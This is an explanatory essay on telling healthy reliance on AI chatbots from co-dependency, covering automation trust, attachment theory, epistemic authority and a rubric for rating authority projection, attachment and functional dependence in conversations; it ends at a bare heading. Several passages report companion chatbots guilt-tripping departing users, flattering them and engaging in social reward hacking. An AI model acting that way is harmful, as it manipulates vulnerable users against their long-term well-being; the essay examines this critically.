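# Telling Healthy Reliance on AI from Co-dependency: Deference to an Expert and Attachment to a Companion

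## What reliance, deference, attachment and co-dependency mean

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Replika for facts, advice, company and comfort, and some come to depend on them. This dependence takes two main forms. In deference, a user accepts the AI's judgement in place of their own because they think it is better informed. In attachment, a user forms an emotional bond with the AI and treats it as a peer, friend, confidant or romantic partner. Attachment becomes co-dependency when the user's self-worth or identity comes to depend on the AI.

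Two people use the same chatbot. One is filling in a tax form and copies the chatbot's figure for a deduction without checking it. The other talks to it most evenings and says it understands them better than anyone. The first is deferring to the chatbot and may face a penalty if the figure is wrong. The second is attached to it but may have friends, a job and no complaints, even though most people would worry about them. Because the kind of relationship a user has with an AI doesn't settle whether they are at risk, we need to judge separately what that relationship is and whether it leads to relational harm, meaning bad consequences that arise in or through the relationship.

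### Reliance and deference

The vocabulary of reliance comes from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controls that predates chatbots. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described two mistakes operators make with automation. Misuse is overreliance, where the operator stops monitoring the machine properly or lets it bias a decision. Disuse is underuse, commonly caused by false alarms, which teach people to ignore the warning. They also described abuse, where designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how the people working alongside the machine will then perform, so bad reliance is not always the user's fault.

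Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give examples of both errors. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite error, rejecting automated controllers and losing much of the benefit.

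Lee and See also separate trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Trust is the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It guides reliance, but workload, time pressure and self-confidence affect reliance too. Deference is narrower than reliance. Someone who pastes a chatbot's figure into a form at midnight just to finish it relies on the chatbot, but defers to it only if they also think it knows better. Some users say this outright ("You know better than me"), and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, labels such statements "authority projection" in the classification rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026).

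Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and rejecting it when it is worse. Lee and See treat this largely as a matter of calibration, which means matching trust to what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. A person may also fail to distinguish between what the machine does well and what it does badly. The taxpayer's chatbot, for example, may explain very well what a deduction is and still give last year's threshold. A user who accepts the explanation but looks up the threshold shows what Lee and See call functional specificity. A user who trusts all the chatbot's answers equally will trust some of them too much or too little, even if that level of trust is sensible on average.

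All of this concerns whether advice is good, so it is little help in understanding someone who talks to a chatbot in the evenings without asking for advice.

### Attachment

To explain attachment to an AI companion, researchers mostly use attachment theory, which the psychiatrist John Bowlby developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. In his account, a child keeps checking whether the caregiver is near and responsive. If so, the child plays and explores. If a threat appears, the child seeks out the caregiver until it feels safe again. *Adult Romantic Attachment* (Fraley and Shaver, 2000) reviews how researchers later extended the theory to adult couples, who also feel safer with a responsive partner nearby and turn to that partner when ill or frightened.

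De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, applies the theory's four markers to chatbots:

- **Proximity maintenance** is a lasting wish to stay close. De Freitas cites interviews by Xie and Pentina with 14 users of the companion chatbot Replika, some of whom kept the app open while they worked.
- **Separation distress** is sadness, grief or longing when the other is absent or lost, for example after an update changes a chatbot's personality.
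- **Safe haven** means turning to the other for comfort in moments of distress.
- **Secure base** means drawing enough security from the bond to go off and do other things, such as pursue a goal or try to make friends.

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) uses the psychologist Mary Ainsworth's distinction between attachment and affectional bonds in general. An affectional bond lasts, concerns one particular figure whom nobody else can replace, matters emotionally, brings a wish for contact, and causes distress when the two are forced apart. For Ainsworth, the bond became an attachment only if the person also sought security and comfort from the other and used them as a secure base for exploring. Hours of use are therefore weak evidence of attachment. Khan and Blagrove point out that even infants do not reliably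 become attached to the adult who does most of their routine care.

Researchers disagree about whether any bond with an AI passes this strict test. De Freitas thinks such bonds show all four markers, though he calls the secure-base evidence the most tentative. Khan and Blagrove find that the conclusions of robot studies often go beyond what the studies can establish. Much writing on chatbots uses "attachment" more loosely, to mean an emotional bond. That meaning is enough to tell the evening talker from the taxpayer, but not to conclude that the talker gets from the chatbot what a child gets from a parent.

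Neither sense of "attachment" implies damage. A secure base is supposed to free people to live their lives. Distress at a loss is also a poor measure of a bond's strength. Fraley and Shaver note that anxious people suffer more at separations than secure people do, so a researcher who measured attachment by distress alone would find anxious people the most attached. The same caution applies to a user who grieves for a chatbot. Emotional reliance means turning to an AI for comfort and for help managing one's feelings, and it is not harmful in itself. It becomes emotional overreliance when it is compulsive, has crowded out other sources of support, or has damaged the user's autonomy.

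Bonds with chatbots resemble parasocial relationships, a term that goes back to a 1956 essay by Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl on radio and television personalities. AURA Lab's reference page *parasocial interaction* gives the example of a viewer who talks back to a nightly news anchor, misses the anchor during holidays and may grieve when the anchor retires, though the two have never met. Bonds with chatbots differ in that a chatbot answers the individual user and adapts to what they write. The exchange is still unequal, because the system responds to the user's disclosures without reciprocity, vulnerability or accountability, as *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) observes.

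### Co-dependency

The word "co-dependency" comes from addiction treatment, where it first described the family of the person with the addiction, such as a wife who covers for her husband's drinking and whose own life shrinks around his. *Co‐Dependency Revisited* (Molina, Taiwo and Grey, 2026), a review of 30 studies, gives the common definition as a pattern of dependency on others at the expense of one's own well-being. Cermak, an early theorist, stressed self-neglect and loss of identity, and proposed that the condition might deserve recognition as a diagnosis.

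Co-dependency has no formal diagnostic criteria, and DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, does not include it. According to The Carlat Report's *Addiction and Family*, the idea entered the pop therapy culture of the 1980s and then fell out of favour, partly because it let the drinker blame someone else. Feminist critics objected that it treated care as a pathology and singled out women for doing what society expected of them. Molina and colleagues still find that co-dependency is consistently associated with distress, low self-esteem and a disrupted sense of identity. Some of the studies they review treat low self-esteem as part of co-dependency and others treat it as a result, but most are correlational, so they cannot show which is right. The same uncertainty applies to a chatbot user whose self-worth seems to depend on the chatbot, because it may have been very low before they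 started using it.

The term "co-dependency" fits AI imperfectly. In its original sense, both people have needs and the co-dependent one is the carer. A chatbot does not need care, and the user is usually the one who receives comfort. Applied to chatbots, the term still describes an attachment in which a person's self-worth or identity has come to depend on the other, in this case the AI, but it is not a diagnosis.

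Functional dependence is difficulty or distress in managing daily life when the AI is unavailable, whatever the user's relationship with it. An office worker who can no longer write an email without a chatbot may feel nothing for it, while a user in love with one may be sad during a week-long outage but still manage daily life.

Some users, however, do take on the carer's role. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 posts from the Replika community on Reddit that mentioned mental health, loneliness, suicide or related subjects. The posts came from 500 usernames and dated from June 2017 to April 2021. Many users described real support, and one called Replika a "lifeline". But some also believed that Replika had feelings and needs they had to attend to, which the researchers call role-taking. One user felt guilty about not talking to Replika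 enough and imagined her sitting by the phone. Another felt "extreme guilt" for having "raised" a depressed Replika, yet could not delete it because it was their best friend. Users who considered deleting their Replika worried about causing a death.

Laestadius and colleagues call this pattern emotional dependence, meaning an excessive attachment that users want to keep up even when it distresses them, and compare it to dysfunctional relationships between people. They argue that role-taking sets it apart from ordinary technology dependence. Users respond to the chatbot as if it had needs and feelings, and may worry that it is lonely, as they wouldn't with a social media feed. Replika encouraged this dependence by generating messages that said it missed its users and described it as "real" and "alive".

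The study cannot show how common any of this is. Negative experiences outnumbered positive ones, 218 posts to 144, but the researchers had searched a single forum for words such as "depressed" and "suicidal", and most posts captured one moment in a user's life. Lonely users also generally said they had been lonely before they found Replika. The posts do show that a user can feel obliged to a program that has no needs. For those users, the old meaning of co-dependency, in which a carer neglects their own needs, fits better than one would expect.

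De Freitas attributes the guilt to caregiving, a second system that works alongside attachment. Attachment moves people to seek comfort when they are distressed, and caregiving moves them to give comfort when someone else seems distressed. A chatbot that acts hurt when the user says goodbye can engage both, so leaving means losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to be in need. He cites an audit of five major companion platforms, which found that all of them used emotionally manipulative messages as users were leaving ("I exist solely for you, remember?").

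### Vertical and horizontal relationships

Relationship framing is the role a user gives the AI in a conversation, such as tool, expert, friend or partner. In a vertical relationship, the user places the AI above themselves, as a pupil might place a teacher. In a horizontal one, the AI is a peer. The role affects what the user's words mean. When a user tells an adviser "I trust you completely", they are making a claim about its accuracy, which a wrong answer would refute. The same words are closer to a claim about loyalty when said to a partner, and a wrong answer about tax would hardly matter.

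A user who defers to an AI places it above themselves, while a user who is attached to one, in most of the cases that worry people, treats it as an equal. But attachment can also be unequal. Attachment theory began with the bond between an infant and the parent who protects it, and Fraley and Shaver note that adult partners frequently swap the roles of protector and protected. Some users are attached to an AI they look up to, as a child is to a parent. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, people mourned a friend or a therapist, and *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, quotes a user who wrote that the AI had been "like a mother to me". The Replika users who felt responsible for a fragile chatbot had placed it, if anything, below themselves. So a description of a user's relationship with an AI has to record both where the user places the AI and how much feeling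 is involved, because neither can be inferred from the other.

### General-purpose assistants and companion apps

Companies sell two kinds of chatbot. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, helps with many tasks, from writing code to planning a holiday. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is designed for friendship or romance. Replika's makers advertised it as a friend with "no judgment, drama, or social anxiety involved". *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines AI companionship by the bonded relationship between human and AI, so the term can cover either kind of chatbot.

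The product affects which kind of relationship a user is likely to form. De Freitas reports research in which Replika users rated their AI companion as closer than every human relationship on the list except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all of their human relationships. Part of that gap may come from the kind of people who download Replika.

But people also use AI products for purposes other than the ones they were marketed for. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes people who used Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. The role can also change within one sitting. Someone might ask an assistant to soften a tense email to a manager, explain why the manager is impossible, and end up talking about whether they are any good at their own job.

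## When deferring to an AI is justified, and why attachment needs a different test

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to somebody else's. His answer is the service conception of authority, in which an authority has to be of use to the people who obey it. His normal justification thesis says, roughly, that people should follow an authority if this makes them more likely to do what they already have good reason to do than deciding for themselves would. An investor who picks shares badly has reason to follow a broker who picks them well, because the investor already wants to make money.

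*Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) applies the idea to belief. An epistemic authority is someone more likely than oneself to be right about a subject. Zagzebski argues that a person who conscientiously judges someone to be such an authority should believe what the authority believes. She also adopts Raz's pre-emption thesis, under which the authority's view replaces the person's own reasons for and against a belief instead of being added to them. For example, a patient who accepts a cardiologist's authority on a drug does not weigh the cardiologist's opinion against a magazine article.

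Zagzebski thinks deferring in this way follows from governing oneself well, though it may sound servile. The person uses their own judgement to decide whom to trust, and can use it again to stop. Her main concern is religious authority, and she allows that a church member may conclude that the church is no more likely than they are to be right about a particular teaching. If the member keeps reaching that conclusion, their trust in the church as a whole should fall too.

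### When the user and the AI disagree

The main argument for pre-emption concerns track records. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions about tax and is right 70% of the time, while an AI is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. Only the person is right in 0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5% of cases, and only the AI is right in 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5%, so they disagree in 36% of cases. The AI is right in about 71% of those disagreements (25.5 out of 36), so the person will be right more often by deferring to it.

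A person who always defers gets 85% of the answers right, while one who tosses a coin to settle every disagreement gets 77.5%. Deferring only some of the time lowers accuracy, which is why Zagzebski wants the authority's verdict to replace a person's own reasons.

If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the person should keep their own answer when the two disagree, however fluent the AI's explanation is. They would disagree in 46% of cases, and the AI would be right in about 39% of those.

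Assuming that the person and the AI make mistakes independently affects these percentages but not the choice of whom to follow, because on yes-or-no questions the more accurate of the two is always right in more of their disagreements. Shared mistakes matter more when the two agree. If their mistakes are independent, an answer that both the person and the 85%-accurate AI give is right 93% of the time. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the person learned about tax from the same outdated web pages as the AI, and very weak evidence if the AI tends to repeat whatever answer the user seems to prefer, which researchers call sycophancy.

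A person can also decline to believe either answer. The philosopher Arnon Keren objected to Zagzebski that suspending judgement is at least a safe second best. In the example with the 85% AI, someone who suspends judgement whenever they disagree with the AI has true beliefs on 59.5% of questions, false beliefs on 4.5% and no belief on the other 36%. Deferring would add true beliefs on 25.5% of questions and false beliefs on 10.5%. Deferring is therefore better unless a false belief does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a true one does good. The harm may be that large for a deduction that could bring a penalty, so it is sensible to look up the rule.

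Zagzebski replies that an authority can also suspend judgement, so a person still does best by believing when the authority believes and suspending judgement when the authority does. This reply applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot's answers reliably show when the evidence is thin.

An AI's average accuracy can also be a poor guide to when to defer to it. An AI that is right about tax 85% of the time overall might be right 95% of the time about general principles, which make up three-quarters of the questions, and 55% of the time about this year's thresholds, which make up the rest. Someone who is right 70% of the time on both should defer to the AI only about the principles.

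### Checking the record and keeping the freedom to withdraw

Few users know either percentage. Under Raz's theory, people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate, so a good track record that nobody can check is not enough. Placani examines and criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

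People can check whether an AI is reliable without understanding how it works. *Of Opaque Oracles* argues this using the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its inner workings are largely unintelligible to the scientists who use it, but they can rely on it if empirical tests have compellingly established its reliability for the job at hand. An ordinary user can run a crude test of a chatbot by noting which of its answers later turn out to be wrong, though many answers are never confirmed or refuted.

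Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks full pre-emption, where an expert's judgment replaces all of one's own reasons, is a mistake with AI even when its record is good. An AI with impressive statistics can seem infallible, so users assume it has already considered whatever they know. It also shows few of the signs, such as hesitation or muddled reasoning, that reveal when a human expert is beyond their competence. And a doctor who drops their own reasoning for an AI's unexplained diagnosis has no basis left for questioning it. Jäger (2015) raises a related objection about human experts in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*. Taken literally, full pre-emption would require someone who has worked out the correct answer to discard their reasoning once they learn that an expert agrees.

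Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, in which the AI's output carries a lot of weight but the user keeps their own reasons. The user defers by default, and withholds or reconsiders in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

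To see how much the last exception can matter, take 1,000 of the tax questions, where the person and the 85% AI disagree on 360. Suppose that on 60 of these the person knows something the AI was never told, such as that they moved house in March, and is right on 50 of the 60. Overruling the AI on those 60 and deferring on the rest gives 890 correct answers instead of 850. This works only if the person can identify those 60 questions. Overconfident people also think they have a reason the AI missed, and they lose some of the benefit of deferring each time they are wrong about that.

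Lange thought an AI should at least be consistently accurate in its domain, come with a way to check its reliability over time, and let users detect when they should stop deferring to it. Few systems met these requirements easily when he wrote. He thought medical imaging tools came close if they had undergone rigorous clinical validation and gave doctors a way to question odd results. General-purpose assistants are harder to check because people ask them about so many subjects, and a user who has seen one do well at tax law may know nothing about its record on drug doses.

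Repeated deference can also erode the freedom to withdraw. Lange worries that specialists who keep deferring will lose the skills they need to catch the AI's mistakes. They would still be free to overrule the AI but would no longer know when to, so they can become functionally dependent on it without any emotional bond.

### Whether an AI can be an authority at all

Some philosophers doubt that an AI can be an epistemic authority, whatever its record. Rico Hauswald, whose work Lange draws on, defines such an authority by its function, as one in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, so some AI systems may qualify. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) disagree in *Experts or Authorities?*. They start from virtue epistemology, which ties knowledge to the knower's intellectual qualities, and conclude that an AI cannot be a genuine expert and can have at most a weak authority in certain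 contexts. Mizrahi (2025) argues in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that a language model cannot be an authority if it cannot take responsibility or be held accountable.

In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to a similar critic that an AI can be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert. Zagzebski goes further and allows that a satellite navigation system can be authoritative for a driver. But she agrees that authority between people is stronger, because it involves trust and someone who intends to help.

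When a user is deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer about tax, its track record matters more than whether it is called an expert. Mizrahi's point about accountability becomes more important if the answer turns out to be wrong. A human accountant may have to answer to a client or a professional body for bad advice, but the chatbot faces no consequences and the user pays the penalty.

### Value judgements

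Counting errors works for tax because a rule eventually settles who was right. Many of the questions people bring to chatbots can't be fully settled this way. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. Whether the land holds endangered species is a question of fact, and an AI may well be better informed about it. But no one has an accuracy record on how much the species should matter compared with people's economic needs.

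Besides the normal justification thesis, Raz's theory has an independence condition, under which authority is justified only where getting the right result matters more than deciding for oneself. Most people would not let a matchmaker choose their spouse, even one with an excellent record.

Zagzebski is less willing to make an exception for moral beliefs. She argues that people can reasonably take them on authority, as they take other beliefs, although they cannot acquire moral understanding that way. A user who accepts that the forest should stay because a chatbot said so may be unable to explain why, or to work out what follows for another forest. Zagzebski also offers a test that does not require checking the belief against an outside fact. A person can defer if they judge that the resulting belief is more likely to survive their own conscientious reflection than one they worked out alone.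 This is helpful, but the person learns only later whether the belief survives, and the test assumes that the reflection is their own. Someone who reflects by asking the same chatbot whether it was right has done little to test the belief.

*Who's in Charge?* turns these concerns into a definition of harm. A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. Values here are the deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences. In the forest example, a chatbot might lead the person to think the land is degraded scrub. It might press them into a view about economic need that they do not really hold. Or the person, short of time, might ask it to write their comment to the planning authority and send one that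 misstates their position.

Under this definition, deference disempowers someone only if it leads to one of those three results. Children properly defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. Losing a skill does not by itself disempower someone either. A sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is just as able to see the world accurately and act on what matters to them.

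The same source compares an AI with a doctor. A doctor controls access to prescription drugs and shapes how patients understand their own health, and so could disempower them. Whether this happens depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest. The medical profession has responded to the risk by training doctors in ethics and making patient autonomy a central principle, and patients still rightly treat doctors as authorities.

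Under the definition, deferring to an accurate but imperfect AI is disempowering each time it replaces a correct belief with a false one, even if the habit of deferring leaves the person better informed. In the tax example, a person who always defers goes from a correct belief to a false one on 10.5% of questions and from a false belief to a correct one on 25.5%. It is also hard to tell whether a value judgement is authentic, because people change their minds about what matters after a good argument as well as after pressure. Later regret, such as "I can't believe I listened to what you said", is some evidence that a judgement was not authentic, but someone whose values have changed permanently may never feel any.

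### Why comfort has no wrong answer to count

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why overreliance on AI is harder to define for emotional engagement than for decisions. When people use AI to make decisions, the test is fairly clear. They have relied on it too much if they accept an answer that is wrong or harmful. Emotional engagement has no comparable test, because a person who talks to a chatbot most evenings for company is not asking it to be right about anything. The obvious alternative is to measure how intense the reliance is, but then somebody has to decide how much comfort from an AI is too much.

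If a user asks a companion whether they should hurt themselves, answering yes is wrong in any relationship. But whether a reply is suitable often depends on the role the AI is playing. An article on the website Stuff imagines a chatbot that changes the subject when a user says they feel depressed. This might be reasonable for a tutor, but it would be a failure of care from a friend or partner.

Even if an AI companion's replies were all suitable, that would not show that a user's attachment to it is healthy. Nguyen and colleagues point out that one supportive message may be fine in itself, while hundreds that encourage a user to withdraw from other people may not be.

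They therefore identify emotional overreliance by the qualities of compulsion, exclusivity and loss of autonomy. A user might, for example, struggle to stop, put the AI ahead of human relationships, or leave important personal judgements to it. They count adverse consequences separately, as relational harm, so that researchers can measure how often the two occur together rather than assume it.

These markers are more useful than hours of use, but none is as clear as a wrong answer. Couples are often exclusive, and nobody takes that alone as a sign of trouble. A housebound widower may confide only in a chatbot because he has no one else, in which case the exclusivity reflects his circumstances more than his bond with it. Nguyen and colleagues count loss of autonomy both as a marker of overreliance and as a relational harm, so it does not clearly separate how someone relies on an AI from what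 happens to them.

One condition for justified deference, the freedom to withdraw, does carry over to attachment. The test has to be whether the user can freely decide to leave, not whether leaving would hurt, since it would hurt to leave most people worth knowing.

### Judging the relationship

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues take a broader approach in *The Code That Binds Us*. They ask what makes relationships between people appropriate and apply the answer to AI assistants. They propose four standards, which are meant only as a minimum, and leave people to decide for themselves what kind of relationship with an AI, if any, they want.

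| Standard | What it asks of a relationship | How a relationship with an AI can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | It does the person some good, and its burdens do not consistently outweigh that good | The AI produces disturbing messages, or bad advice that the user follows out of trust |
| Flourishing | It leaves the person room to grow into who they want to be | Constant agreement gives the user no reason to rethink anything |
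| Autonomy | The person acts on their own motives and has consented freely and with enough information | Attachment makes it hard to leave, and this is used to influence the user |
| Care | The more powerful party attends to the other's needs | The company withdraws a service on which the user has come to depend |

The standards can reveal problems that we would miss by looking only for compulsive use. A Replika user quoted by Manzini and colleagues liked having a companion without family, children or friends to deal with: "I'm in control, and I can do what I want." That user may be happy and able to stop at any time. Under the flourishing standard, the concern is that someone who gets used to a companion with no will of its own may come to expect the same of people. This is a prediction about how character changes over many years, and Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that little is known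 about the long-term effects of AI assistants.

Care differs from the others because an AI can imitate concern without feeling any. Manzini and colleagues therefore place the duty of care on the developer, whom they treat as a third party to every relationship between a user and an AI. In their example, which involves no emotional bond, a visually impaired person decides not to join a healthcare programme that would help them get around the city because their AI assistant already does this. If the company then drops the feature, the user loses that help, even if the directions were accurate.

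Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that their standards come from Western ethical traditions and may not suit someone who turns to an AI because it is not a person. They also acknowledge that the standards leave a lot to judgement, since a relationship can do well on benefit and badly on flourishing, and there is no rule for weighing one against the other.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that asking users whether they are content is not enough, because a long relationship with an AI can change what a person wants and how they judge what they get. If a companion gradually leads its user to prefer conversation without disagreement, and then provides it, the user will report being satisfied. Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue, often assumes that those goals exist before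 anyone uses the system and stay fixed. Socioaffective alignment also aims to match an AI to a person's goals, but takes account of how the person and the AI influence each other.

Attachment to an AI goes wrong through what Kirk and colleagues call social reward hacking. The AI uses social cues to shape the user's preferences and perceptions to serve a short-term target, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, while harming the user's long-term well-being. Examples include flattery and emotional appeals that discourage a user from leaving. A system trained to win approval may learn to flatter without anyone intending it, because flattery wins approval.

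Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts within a person's own interests, rather than a score to replace the error rate, and connect each to a basic psychological need. The first is between what the user wants now and what would help them later, which bears on competence. If a companion always drafts a user's difficult messages to a sister, the user feels relieved but gets no practice at writing them. The second concerns autonomy, and is about how people can keep making their own choices when the relationship keeps reshaping their preferences. The third is between company from an AI and company from people, and bears on the need to feel connected. Loneliness often comes before a strong attachment to an AI, so the AI may relieve it while also making it easier not to see anyone.

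### Choice and the provider's interest

Adults are entitled to choose their own attachments, and someone who is fond of a chatbot, sees their friends and sleeps well does not obviously need to justify that fondness. Some people also benefit from attachment to an AI companion. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which users said their companions eased loneliness and even helped them through suicidal thoughts. Manzini and colleagues accept that it would be hard to demand self-improvement from relationships with AI when nobody demands it of human friendships, many of which are also unequal.

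The usual reply is that the company selling the product has helped to shape the choice. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive, who described the appeal of something "always there for you, that never criticises you" and asked how anyone could fail to fall in love with it. Most friends criticise each other sometimes, but a company that earns more when users stay longer has a reason to offer a companion that never does. Manzini and colleagues expect commercial pressure to favour assistants that meet immediate wants, partly because clicks and ratings are much easier to measure than what people would want on reflection.

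This reply is strong, but it proves less than people sometimes think. Pubs and dating apps also profit from people's wish for company, and that does not show that any particular customer is worse off. Providers have the same commercial interest when a general-purpose assistant flatters someone about their business plan, so that interest does not count against attachment in particular. The reply does support asking more of providers, for instance that they not design companions to make users feel guilty for leaving.

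It also makes consent harder to establish. Kirk and colleagues describe a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot without wanting to and felt "emotionally hijacked". Manzini and colleagues doubt that accepting terms and conditions at the start can cover such cases, because users cannot foresee what the relationship will become. Someone who downloads an app to practise Spanish has not agreed to become so attached that, six months later, they cannot imagine life without it.

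## How to classify a conversation by the relationship the user describes

Anyone judging whether a relationship with an AI is going wrong first has to work out what kind of relationship it is, often from a conversation alone. The appendix to *Who's in Charge?* gives detailed rules for doing this. The rules are instructions for a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, which reads one conversation at a time and rates it from none (0) to severe (3) on several scales.

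Three of these scales, or schemas, concern how the user relates to the AI: authority projection, attachment and co-dependency, and functional dependence, which the appendix calls "reliance and dependency." Another schema, vulnerability, concerns the user's circumstances, such as a bereavement or a mental health crisis. Each conversation gets a separate rating on every schema, so a user can score high on several or none. The model has to base its ratings on what the user writes or reports doing, not on guesses about their state of mind.

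### Authority projection

A user projects authority onto the AI when they say, in effect, that its judgement ranks above their own. One check suggested in the rules is to try rephrasing the user's statement as "your judgment supersedes mine". "You know better than me about this" counts, but "What do you think?" does not, even if the user asks it twenty times. "That makes sense, I'll try it" doesn't count because it only expresses agreement. Telling a chatbot "you are an expert lawyer" doesn't count either, because people write this to get better answers.

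This makes authority projection much narrower than deference. The taxpayer who copies a chatbot's figure into a form without checking it has deferred to the chatbot, but scores zero for authority projection unless they also say that it knows best. A user who silently does everything a chatbot recommends also scores zero. *Who's in Charge?* has a separate schema, action distortion potential, for users who hand over their decisions, but it covers only decisions that involve the user's values, such as whether to leave a partner. Copying a tax figure is a technical task, so neither schema would record it.

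An advantage of the narrow test is that two readers can more easily agree on whether a user wrote "you know better than me" than on why the user followed advice, which is seldom clear from a transcript. But the test picks out people who talk about deferring, and they may not be the people who defer most.

It also works in one direction only. A user who calls the AI their servant has put themselves above it, and scores zero.

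### Attachment and co-dependency

The second schema puts attachment and co-dependency on one scale. It measures how far the user's sense of self, worth or identity has become tied to the AI, in a relationship between equals. At the mild level, the user is attached but not co-dependent. They look forward to a chat over a cup of tea, but their self-worth doesn't depend on it. At the moderate level, the AI's approval has started to affect how they see themselves. The severe level is meant for people whose self-worth or identity has come to depend on the AI, and who may no longer know which thoughts are their own.

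The classification depends mainly on the user's stance towards the AI, whatever the topic. Suppose two people each discuss their divorce with a chatbot. One wants to know what to ask a solicitor, gets a list of questions and says thank you. The other says that they would rather talk to the chatbot than to their sister, and that its approval means more to them than hers. Only the second person shows attachment. A user can also be attached to a chatbot while discussing spreadsheets with it.

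### Functional dependence

Functional dependence is rated by how well the user manages when the AI is unavailable. If they can manage normally without it, the rating is "none", however much they use it. For example, exchanging a hundred messages with a chatbot about a bug does not show that a programmer is dependent. The rules' examples include a user who is dependent because they cannot decide what to have for lunch without wanting to open the app and ask.

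A model that reads one conversation seldom has evidence of how the user copes during an outage unless the user mentions it, for example by saying that they sent an email without the AI's help last week and worried about it all day. A rating of "none" can therefore mean that the user copes well or that the subject never came up.

The schema's examples also don't consistently fit its question. Its four examples of people with no dependence, including someone preparing to ask for a raise and someone who manages their diabetes well, appear word for word in the vulnerability schema. They describe people with stable lives but reveal little about how those people would cope without a chatbot. Another example, rated moderate, describes someone who uses the AI to rehearse difficult conversations with a partner. When it is unavailable, they have the conversations anyway but feel less prepared, which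 sounds mild at most by the schema's own question.

The table gives an example of each rating, adapted from the appendix.

| Rating | Authority projection | Attachment and co-dependency | Functional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tells the AI that its code doesn't work and to fix it | Thanks the AI for help with a problem | Manages normally without the AI |
| Mild | Says the AI knows better about nutrition, but keeps their own authority on most things | Enjoys regular chats and has begun to think of the AI as a friend | Feels odd studying without the AI |
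| Moderate | Says repeatedly that the AI is smarter and knows best | Would rather confide in the AI than in friends | Comes back three times in a day because nothing else calms them |
| Severe | Calls the AI their sovereign guide and asks for its blessing before acting | Cannot tell where their own thoughts end and the AI's begin | Asks whether to get out of bed, what to wear and whether to eat |

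### How frequency, stakes and intensity affect the rating

To rate a conversation, the model first measures how often the user makes relevant statements. Several related statements in one message count as a single instance. One instance in every 5 to 10 messages is high density, one in 10 to 15 is moderate, and one in 15 to 20 is low. Rarer instances generally don't form a pattern, unless the conversation is very long or the stakes are very high.

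In an invented chat of 40 messages, half from the user and half from the chatbot, the two discuss whether the user should stop taking a prescribed drug. The user asks "What do you think?" eight times, which doesn't count towards authority projection. They also write "You know better than me, and I trust your judgement over mine", "You're always right" and "I should just listen to you" in three separate messages, which do count. The first of these contains two statements but counts once, so there are three instances in 40 messages, or about one in 13, which is moderate density.

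The rating also depends on the stakes. Medical treatment is a high-stakes subject, so a moderate rating for authority projection seems right. The same three statements might be only mild if the user were choosing a film. The rating would also be lower if the user kept objecting ("Are you sure? My doctor said the opposite"), because people who argue with an AI are not treating its judgement as final. A severe rating would normally require the user to cast themselves as something like the AI's child, pupil or servant, and to defer to it in several areas of life.

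The count is inexact because the schemas do not specify whether the chatbot's replies count as messages. If only the user's 20 messages count, three instances are about one in every seven messages, which is high density. The rules also contain a puzzling example, in which a user tells the AI that it is the expert on ADHD and that they will trust its judgement completely. The example is listed under mild, with a note that it is above mild because the stakes are high. The researchers tell the model to use its judgement rather than a rigid formula, so careful readers could reasonably rate the same conversation differently.

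Intensity can matter more than frequency, especially for attachment. Looking forward to a conversation suggests a mild rating, wishing for one right now suggests moderate, and having no sense of self without the AI suggests severe. A user who says six times that they enjoy the chats may still be only mildly attached, while one who says just once in a 40-message chat that they don't know who they are without the AI may get a severe rating. One acute crisis can also justify a severe rating for functional dependence if the user is in extreme distress and will not turn to anyone else.

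Giving a single alarming statement this much weight makes sense because few people would repeat it every ten messages. But people also exaggerate, and "I'd be nothing without you" means little if the chatbot has just fixed a spreadsheet.

### The same sentence said to a companion and to an expert

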